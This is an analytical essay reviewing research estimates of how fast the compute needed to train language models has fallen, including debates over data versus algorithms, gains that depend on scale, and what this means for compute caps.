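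Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because newer models usually have more compute as well. If every developer uses ten times the compute every two years, and scores rise by 20 points over the same time, all of these explanations fit perfectly:

| Points added by ten times the compute | Points a year from everything else | Implied algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | none |
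| 10 | 5 | 3.2 times a year |
| 5 | 7.5 | 32 times a year |

Ho and colleagues tried to get around this by estimating k separately. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Then they compared models of different sizes within the same family, such as Meta's Llama 2, whose members share an algorithm and training data. Differences within a family should come from compute alone. With natural logarithms, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of

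e^(Δb/k),

where Δb is the yearly rise in b among the leading models. Their averages were k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, which gives a factor of about 6.

Ho and colleagues had only three usable model families, each with four models. Llama 2 alone implies fourfold progress a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and they don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7 times a year, but this is probably too low. Newer models with more compute also have better algorithms, so the estimate of k includes the effect of both.

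### What the estimates say

| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | – |
| Computer vision | 2.5 times | 1.8 to 6 (80%) |
| Predicting text, 2012–2023 | about 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| General capability (Rosetta Stone) | about 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 (80%) |

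The computer vision figure is from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), as Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* reports it. The text figure is the best-known one and comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study that also estimated Chinchilla's gain. It fitted a statistical model of prediction error and found that the compute needed halved about every 8 months. Over the whole period, this came to a factor of 22,000. (Taken over all eleven years, 22,000 means a halving about every nine months, a small difference beside the error margin.)

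Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, has since openly criticized such figures. In a post on software progress for Epoch AI, he writes that his 2024 model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that this could make the true rate as much as nine times slower. Ho still thinks that progress of several times a year is likely, because different estimation methods support it. His own best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, though he says this guess could easily change.

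The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper uses the direct method. It takes a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, it finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fits a line to their compute over time. Compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Individual lines range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which is too wide a range to rely on any single line.

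One pair of models makes the higher rates more believable. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall 40-fold a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and uses more compute to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

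Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that MIRI's result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which he said had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. When MIRI reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thinks the method overstates progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks and because reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. But he agrees that threefold a year is too low for catching up. MIRI forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 20-fold over the following year, and Shah forecast about 13-fold.

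### Why catching up is easier

A developer that wants to match an existing model can use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho's post gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of Google's language model BERT and took 3 percent as much compute to train. Counting only DistilBERT's training, this is a more than thirtyfold reduction in training compute. But DistilBERT's training required BERT, so a developer starting with neither model would have needed 103 percent of BERT's compute to train both.

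The usual count leaves this out because it includes only the compute for the new model. The same is true of synthetic data, which is training text written by an existing model. Both techniques can greatly reduce the compute needed to copy an ability without reducing the compute needed to reach it for the first time.

A follower also knows that the goal is possible, and may know something about how the leader reached it. The first model to reach a score may also have used more compute than it needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3, scored in the same band, and is thought to have used much less compute. That difference did not come from a tenfold improvement in algorithms discovered during that week.

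Progress at the frontier is harder to measure. To find out how much algorithms have improved there since 2012, someone would have to train a model with 2012 methods and an enormous amount of compute, which nobody has done. MIRI notes that the old methods might do very badly in such a test if their returns from extra compute diminish quickly. Better algorithms would then be worth even more at the frontier than in catching up. So the catch-up rate may not be a ceiling on the frontier rate, and it is poor evidence of how fast the frontier can move with the same chips.

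### What has actually changed in the algorithms

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software had become ten times more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Ho finds it hard to see how the differences between the two models could produce so large a gain, because they are recognisably the same kind of network.

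Byrnes added up the known improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018. He started after the switch to the Transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use, and left out Chinchilla's better split between model size and amount of training text. Both changes seem to be worth more in larger models. The biggest improvement he counts is the mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights for each token, as Kimi K2.6 does. He estimates that it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 or 3. Five smaller changes, including a different way of encoding word order, together give a factor of less than 1.5. He allows another factor of 2 for everything else, such as Muon, a newer rule for adjusting the weights during training.

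These factors multiply to about 9. Byrnes concludes that such changes have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. That is far below a threefold gain each year, which would have compounded to about 2,200-fold over seven years.

Byrnes also separates out two kinds of work that are hard to express as a saving in compute. The first is new forms of attention that let models handle long texts without running out of memory. These are useful, but he found no good figure for the benefit. The second is getting more out of particular chips, which takes engineers a lot of effort. FlashAttention, a more efficient way of running attention, made some training setups three times faster. These gains are limited because no chip can be busy more than 100 percent of the time, and larger clusters lose more time to communication. One reader of Byrnes's essay collected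 published figures for how much of their chips' theoretical speed large training runs achieve. The figure was 46 percent for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 39 percent for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025, so it stayed roughly the same despite the engineers' work.

Byrnes thinks this work leads to double counting. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' speed, then buys more chips and falls to 40 percent because a larger number is harder to coordinate. If clever programming brings it back to 60 percent, the company could call the recovery a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But anyone who multiplies that gain by the growth in chips counts the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that such double counting explains part of Dario Amodei's estimate that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year, a rate that would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years.

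Some of the replies to Byrnes are persuasive. One reader pointed out that Amodei was guessing at the rate in 2025 and didn't claim that it had been the same for seven years. Byrnes accepted the correction but still thinks Amodei's description implies at least a 3,000-fold gain, which he finds implausible. He also admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows more about it than almost anyone. Byrnes relies on experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, and another reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that those experiments don't include. Gundlach replied that the experiments covered only the period up to 2023 and that he considers several of the later techniques important.

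The most serious objection to Byrnes's low total is that it leaves out post-training. He excludes it because it gives models new abilities and doesn't fit neatly into a measure of efficiency. But a smaller model with good post-training can match a larger one without it, which is a saving in compute by the usual definition. Multiplying Byrnes's 9 by the factor of about 3 that Ho and Berg credit to reasoning training gives about 27. Earlier post-training techniques would add more. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that each one usually improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. These gains may overlap, and developers publish too little about post-training for anyone to say how fast they accumulate. Byrnes's total is therefore good evidence that changes to the network itself have brought modest gains, but much weaker evidence that the gains from algorithms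 as a whole have been modest.

### How much came from better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of the progress compute doesn't explain came from better training data, so it shouldn't be called "algorithmic progress". Early developers scraped text from the web and did little to clean it. Developers now filter web text heavily, pay experts to write new text and generate a lot more with other models.

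Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining old and new training recipes with old and new datasets. They took seven published recipes for building and training a model, from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo 2's, which they used for 2025, and seven public text datasets from the same years. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, starts from a scrape of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

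They then trained small models from scratch on different combinations, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model, and looked for the best split between model size and amount of text at every budget. They compared the combinations by how much compute each needed to reach the same score on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. Comparing prediction error would have been unfair because each model had trained on different text.

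From 2019 to 2025, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Because these factors multiply, the fairest way to divide the credit is to compare their logarithms, and by that measure about two thirds of the gain came from data.

Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, so the newest recipe with the newest text needs about 15 times less compute than the pair from six years earlier. If the two gains were fully independent, it would need 44 times less. The gap suggests that much of the compute saved by one improvement is also saved by the other, though some of the gap may be noise, because they ran each of the 49 combinations of recipe and text only once. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the text explains 88 percent of the variation in scores across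 the combinations.

Even the combined rate of 1.57 times a year is well below the threefold a year of the 2024 study. Patel and Han give several reasons. Their largest runs used about a fifty-millionth of the compute that went into Grok 4, and many improvements to recipes matter only in large models. Some of the most important ones keep big training runs from breaking down rather than saving compute at a given size. Good filtering probably also matters more for small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. A huge model needs so much text that, after strict filtering, its developer would have to train it on the same pages dozens of times. All of this makes data look more important in their experiment than it is at the frontier.

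On the other hand, they left out synthetic data, distillation and expert-written text, and including them might have increased data's share. They mostly compared selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to what better selection can do.

The measured benefit of better data also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did worse on OLMES than models trained on the older OpenWebText. OLMES mostly asks multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so it measures little of what a model learns about programming. The 2024 study instead measured how well models predict text, and Byrnes argues that better training data helps only slightly with predicting a fixed collection of text. This may be why data looks like a minor factor in work based on prediction error and a major one in work based on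 tests such as OLMES.

Byrnes gives data a similar role in explaining nanochat's low cost. He suggests that the factor of 600 is the product of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from using the chips more efficiently and 8 from better text. But he chose these numbers to see whether his view could fit the total, so they don't confirm Patel and Han's result.

An example from one of Byrnes's readers shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of data and algorithms. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute that two model families from 2023 needed to reach the same score on a test of common sense. The reader credited better methods, though he couldn't name one that would explain the gap. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody has used Gopher's algorithm to train a model on the other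 models' text, so either explanation could be right.

Synthetic data partly blurs the distinction between data and algorithms, because the text is data but the method for producing it is an algorithm. The same is true of distillation. One reader argued that distillation should bring a single jump in efficiency, after which small models would improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that this is enough to keep costs falling. If last year's best model can be used to train a student model with 100 billion weights to reach some score, this year's better model may be able to get a student with 40 billion weights to the same score. The model needed for a given level of ability then keeps getting smaller, but only as long as somebody keeps training better large models.

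Finding better data also takes compute. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, observed that much of the progress in training text looks like something automated researchers could achieve by training models on different text and comparing the results. Millidge wrote in 2025, though, that new network designs and rules for adjusting the weights may be starting to contribute more than they had between 2022 and 2024.

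### If training compute stopped growing

All these estimates concern the compute needed to match performance that some model has already reached. If that compute falls sixfold a year, a developer could match Grok 4, which took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, with about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later. That helps a rival that only wants to match Grok 4, but not xAI if its customers by then expect a better model.

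The Rosetta Stone scale can be used to estimate roughly how much progress at the frontier depends on new compute. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held fixed, better algorithms and data would have added about 0.3 points a year, which is close to the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Increasing training compute 5 times a year would add 0.27 points (k · ln 5). The two contributions are about equal, and their sum of about 0.57 is close to the measured gain.

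This result is uncertain because k is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that progress at fixed compute is between 0.1 and 0.5 points a year, so if training compute had not grown, the frontier might have advanced at anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths of its actual pace. Their values of k also imply that ten times the compute is still worth between six and ten months of progress.

Even the lower half of that range may be too optimistic for developers with a fixed stock of chips. Ho and colleagues measured the gains from algorithms and data during years when developers were also getting many more chips, which they used for experiments and synthetic data as well as final training runs. Without those extra chips, algorithms might have improved more slowly.

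## Whether efficiency gains depend on large scale

Most estimates of algorithmic progress treat a better method as a fixed multiplier, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small training run should also halve it for a large one. If some methods save far more in large runs, part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), with the experiments that Byrnes relied on for his low estimate. They started from the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports, and tried to trace it to particular innovations.

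### Taking a modern model apart

They first built a small Transformer of 3.6 million weights from current components. Then they swapped one component at a time for an older version, retrained the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. (At that loss, a model gives the right token an average probability of about 0.5 percent, so these are very weak models.)

| Newer component | Older component | Compute saved by the newer one |
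|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedule for the size of adjustments | Older schedule | under 1.05 times |

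Each of these changes improves efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their combined gain is smaller than the separate figures suggest. The separate gains from four of them, excluding AdamW, multiply to 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues replaced all four at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing one old component in a new model can therefore overstate the gain from its replacement.

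They also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading kind of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a summary of fixed size, while a Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. At a loss of 5.3, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7.

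These combined figures come from lines fitted through many training runs. Individual runs give 2.7 instead of 1.33 for the four newer components, and 5.9 instead of 7.9 for the whole change from the LSTM. The overlap among the newer components may therefore be smaller than the fitted lines suggest, but the total is well below 21.7 either way.

The experiments left out three improvements. Published estimates of their gains are a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better training text and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Including them brings the total gain for small models to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

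### Why the Transformer's lead grows

To find out whether the missing factor came from scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the size of the weight adjustments separately for each kind of network. In both cases the loss fell with training compute C roughly as

L − 1.9 = k · C^(−a),

where 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 1,700 times the compute with a Transformer and 31,000 times with an LSTM. (Both need far more than the 90 times implied by the exponent of 0.154 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for Transformers, but that figure came from different text and a different way of dividing it into tokens.)

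If a Transformer using compute C performs as well as an LSTM using g times as much, then

k_T · C^(−0.093) = k_L · (gC)^(−0.067),

and solving for g gives

g ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39.

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute thus multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. If the exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the advantage would be the same at every scale. The measured advantage also grew with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues lowered the target for the reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5, the Transformer's advantage rose from 7.9 to 29. Extending the lines to the compute that developers typically used in 2017 gives an advantage of 77. *Algorithmic progress in language models* put the Transformer's gain much lower, at 7.2, with a 95 percent range of 3.3 to 45.7.

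The newer components had almost no effect on the exponent. A "retro" Transformer with all four older components had an exponent of 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as equal to 0.093, but the difference would add up to a factor of about 1.7 over a hundred-thousandfold increase in compute.

### A mistake that did little harm in small models

The other scale-dependent improvement corrected a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making the model larger. Their formula had the number of weights growing as C^0.73 and the amount of text as only C^0.27, where C is compute. Their experiments used small models, left some weights out of the count and handled the start of training in a way that distorted the results. Chinchilla's developers later found that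 model size and training text should grow at about the same rate.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the mistake would cost by putting Kaplan's recommendations into the Chinchilla scaling law. Their formula gives these values:

| Training compute | Weights, Kaplan | Weights, Chinchilla | Compute saved by the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.27 billion | 0.23 billion | almost none |
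| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion | 1.8 billion | 1.8 times |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion | 5.8 billion | 3.7 times |
| 10²³ | 220 billion | 15 billion | 7.3 times |
| 10²⁴ | 1,200 billion | 41 billion | 18 times |

(The fitted law favours smaller models than the rule of 20 tokens per weight.)

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that this explains why nobody corrected the mistake until 2022. The mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs. A developer limited to 10¹⁹ FLOP would have gained almost nothing from the correction and had little chance of noticing the mistake.

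The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's formula, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether this was true for many models. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights, whereas following the formula would have meant about 720 billion for the same compute. Under the Chinchilla law, the correction would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 13 for that larger model but only about 4 for the real Gopher. The saving still grows with scale, but developers may have gained less than the table suggests.

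### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level the trend for notable models had reached by 2023. This is well below the frontier, since DeepMind had used about 45 times as much compute to train Chinchilla in 2022.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's formula | 352 times | 72% |
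| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The last factor combines 1.33 for the four newer components with 2 for the mixture of experts. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total. Efficiency would have grown about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the study with the 22,000 figure.

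The two totals differ by a factor of 6.5. The 3,360 total leaves out the estimates for text and tokens because Gundlach and colleagues consider them too uncertain. Including them would reduce the difference to a factor of about 1.3. That agreement would be weak confirmation, because the 22,000 figure may be about ten times too high if Parker Whitfill's criticism is right.

The total of 3,360 is very uncertain because it depends on extending the lines far beyond the experiments. By the usual formula, the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the lines are extended to about 65,000 times that amount. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller, the total would be 485, and if it were 25 percent larger, the total would be 35,860, even if the lines still passed through the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Without that condition, the range is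 17 to 2.16 million, but many of those lines would no longer fit the experiments. An earlier version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gave a total of 6,930 for the same period, about twice the later figure.

The LSTM's exponent is probably the weakest part of this estimate. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers but have published very little on large LSTMs. Plain gradient descent also seemed unsuitable for Transformers until researchers found better settings, which brought it close to newer methods. Better settings might likewise give the LSTM a steeper curve and reduce the factor of 352. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones at every size. They trained all their models on passages of only 128 tokens, so we can infer little from the experiments about handling long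 texts.

These doubts weaken the estimate of the total gain more than they weaken the main result, because the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every version of the sensitivity test. But the study covers innovations only through 2023, so it excludes reasoning training and newer ways of scaling mixture-of-experts models.

### Progress compared with what?

A gain that grows with scale also makes the yearly rate of progress depend on which older method the analyst uses for comparison. Suppose a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer each year, changing only the amount of compute. Its advantage over an LSTM grows because compute grows, by 63 percent a year on the fitted lines if compute rises at its historical rate. Measured against a dense Transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, the rate of progress is zero, because the dense model needs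 about twice as much compute to match the new model every year.

| Year | Gain over an LSTM, if it starts at 1,000 | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1,630 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 2,657 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 4,331 times | 2 times |

Both columns describe the same models, and their developer has discovered nothing since year 0. The growing advantage over an LSTM accurately reflects how badly an LSTM would perform at that scale. But nobody is still choosing between a large LSTM and a large Transformer, so the advantage doesn't show how much better next year's methods will be than today's. A current method is a more useful comparison for forecasting progress.

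Scale also affects how the gains are divided among developers. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues counted improved efficiency only about 20-fold in total. Hardware following Moore's law, with chips doubling in power every two years, would have improved about 32-fold over a decade. A university group training tiny models would therefore have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms, while the same published algorithms made a large company's training thousands of times more efficient.

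### Innovations that work at any scale

The same question has a direct bearing on export controls, which restrict who can buy advanced chips. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide innovations into "compute-dependent" ones, whose main benefits appear in large runs, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at every scale. They count the Transformer and the mixture of experts as compute-dependent, and rotary encoding and layer normalisation as compute-independent. (Layer normalisation is a way of rescaling the network's internal numbers.)

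Many of Sanderson and colleagues' estimates come from published results. In the paper that introduced the Transformer, an older translation system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a small Transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, about 23 times less. A larger Transformer matched a group of older models with about 52 times less compute. Sanderson and colleagues therefore put the Transformer's gain at 20 to 50 times. They estimate much smaller gains, of 1.7 times each, for rotary encoding and layer normalisation.

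They also tested five innovations on small copies of GPT-2. Each figure is the compute the plain model needed divided by the compute the modified version needed, so a figure below 1 means the innovation made training less efficient.

| Change | Model of about 50 million weights | Model of about 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
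| Multi-query attention (saves memory by sharing part of the calculation) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the classification works, because the first two changes hurt the small model but barely harmed the larger one. Compute-independent innovations could still improve models if the supply of chips stopped growing. But the last three changes together lost about half their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, they would save very little compute in a large model. The three changes help at both sizes tested, but these results don't show that the gain is independent of compute.

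The gains from the last three changes also nearly multiply, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found large overlaps between other components. Neither experiment used models anywhere near the frontier. Sanderson and colleagues tested only two sizes and stopped training after about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. Their figure for sparse attention in the larger model is also inconsistent with its loss. That version finished with a clearly lower loss than the plain model, so by their definition its gain should have been more than 1. If the loss is right, the gain from sparse attention grew even more with size than the table shows, which would support their classification.

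Sanderson and colleagues' largest example of what algorithms can do with fewer chips is DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million chip-hours, on better chips, and performed about as well or worse. Sanderson and colleagues treat this elevenfold difference as rough evidence for the value of the mixture of experts. But DeepSeek changed many other things too, and the comparison doesn't adjust for differences in training text, so it is poor evidence for how much any one innovation helped. It is still good evidence that a developer with restricted hardware can get close to the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 was also a large training run, so it doesn't show what algorithms can do at small scale.

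### Progress at a fixed size

Algorithms would have improved more slowly if training runs had stayed small, according to a rough estimate in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of the MIT results. With compute growing as it did, that version implies a gain of 21,400 times from 2017 to 2025, a doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155 times, a doubling about every 13 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

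Even a doubling time of 13 months probably makes progress look steadier than it would have been, because most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. If that switch made training runs of roughly this size about 77 times more efficient, all other improvements together only about doubled efficiency in eight years. A developer already using Transformers would have seen very little improvement in how efficiently a small model learned to predict text.

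Forethought thinks the MIT study may still understate the importance of scale because it assumes that mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every scale. Forethought cites one paper that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP; in both, the gain grows with compute. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and part of the gains may come from newer designs. Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise the MIT study's total from 3,360 to about 11,800 and attribute an even larger share to scale.

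Larger scale can also make an innovation less useful. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, another paper that Forethought cites, claims that removing poor text helps small training runs but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. If so, the large gains from better text that Patel and Han measured in small models would shrink in larger ones.

All of this evidence concerns training models to predict text. Reasoning training has probably improved recent models more, but nobody has published a comparable measurement of it across scales. Some dependence on scale is plausible because a model can learn from rewards for correct answers only if it sometimes gets the answer right, and a very small model may almost never do so. Forethought considers strong scale dependence likely for reasoning training but calls the evidence inconclusive.

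Whether efficiency gains depend on scale matters for proposals to limit AI by capping the size of training runs. One draft international agreement would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its authors also want to restrict research on algorithms, because they expect the compute needed for a given level of ability to fall threefold a year. Forethought argues that if most past gains depended on scale, ability would rise more slowly under such a cap, and restrictions on research would be less necessary. But developers could still use distillation to copy the abilities of any existing larger model, so the argument is more convincing for abilities that no model has yet reached.

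Algorithmic progress was slow at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but it could be faster at a fixed, much higher level of compute. Forethought suggests that larger training runs may make new kinds of algorithm worth using, so developers who stopped scaling at 10²⁷ or 10³² FLOP might still have many to find. Past rates would then be a poor guide to whether progress would be fast or slow.

### What developers were looking for

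Economists usually write the combined effect of algorithms and compute as

capability = A × T,

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is training compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that the MIT results show conclusively that this formula is wrong. "Conclusively" is stronger than those small experiments justify, but the results do count against it. As an extreme alternative, they consider

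capability = min(A, T) × T.

Suppose algorithms (A) and compute (T) both start at 100, so that capability is 10,000 under either formula. If algorithms become three times better and compute stays the same, the first formula gives 30,000. The second still gives 10,000, because developers don't have enough compute to use the better algorithms. If compute triples as well, both formulas give 90,000. Capability under the second formula can never exceed T², however good the algorithms become. On this view, a breakthrough in algorithms could have no effect for years, until somebody built enough chips to use it.

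Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation of the same evidence. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for methods that helped only in small runs, or for methods that needed far more compute than they could get, which they couldn't have tested. If compute stopped growing for a long time, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for this tendency of incentives to shape what people invent. If this explanation is right, the past record partly reflects what developers chose to work on, and progress with fixed compute could be faster than that record suggests.

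Cunningham and colleagues point to academic laboratories, which already work this way to some extent because they can't afford large runs. But this example also counts against their explanation, because many academics have had small budgets for years, and the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could identify at small scale are still modest. Academics may not have been looking very hard for methods that help only at small scale, though, since they often want their methods to work for large companies too.

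Karpathy's nanochat matched GPT-2 at far lower cost, even after allowing for better hardware, which is some evidence that deliberate work on small models improves efficiency. But in Byrnes's rough breakdown, better training text contributed more than better learning algorithms, and some of that text came from filtering far more of the web than GPT-2's developers had used. Nanochat also benefited from years of research at companies whose compute was growing, so we can't infer from it how much Karpathy would have found if everyone's compute had stayed at GPT-2's level.

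## Whether better algorithms can be found without more compute

AI researchers can rarely work out by reasoning alone whether a new method will help, so they train one model with it and one without it and compare the two. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas. It tests each one with a thousandth of the compute planned for its final training run, then the ten best with a twentieth, and then the best two with half. The three rounds use 0.1, 0.5 and 1 times the compute of the final run, or 1.6 times in total. The last round uses most of this compute, and the laboratory needs it only because smaller tests can't show for certain which ideas will work in a large model.

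Real companies spend an even larger share of their compute on experiments. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs took less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute. A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what already works, but MiniMax and Z.ai are both followers and still needed them. MiniMax did spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and Epoch AI considers three companies too few to settle whether followers need fewer experiments.

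Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, argues that the algorithms that improve large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. If he is right, a lab with a fixed stock of chips would run out of good ideas that it had enough compute to test. The history of published methods only partly supports this view.

### What past discoveries cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used for the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded how fast the researchers' hardware was, because some methods need many chips for a short time.

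| Innovation | Operations in the experiments | Speed of the hardware (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splitting text into tokens) | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm (rescaling the network's internal numbers) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO (spreading a model's training over many chips) | negligible | 50,000 |

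A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Many of these are faster ways of doing exactly the same calculation, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to check the result. But they still needed many chips. ZeRO's developers, for example, used hardware about as fast as 50 Nvidia H100s.

Barnett found that about half of the 36 would have been possible with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half with hardware no faster than eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

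The Transformer is a problem for Josephson's argument. Its advantage grows with scale, and it may account for most of the efficiency gained since 2012, yet its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips, using about a twelve-millionth of the compute that later went into Grok 4. But they could not have known from those runs how well the method would work at Grok 4's size. That became clear only after other people paid for larger runs.

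Barnett's totals leave out that later testing, as well as failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, post-training and everything that companies keep secret. So researchers used more compute than the totals show, perhaps a lot more. They could still have needed less, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to limit how much compute they use.

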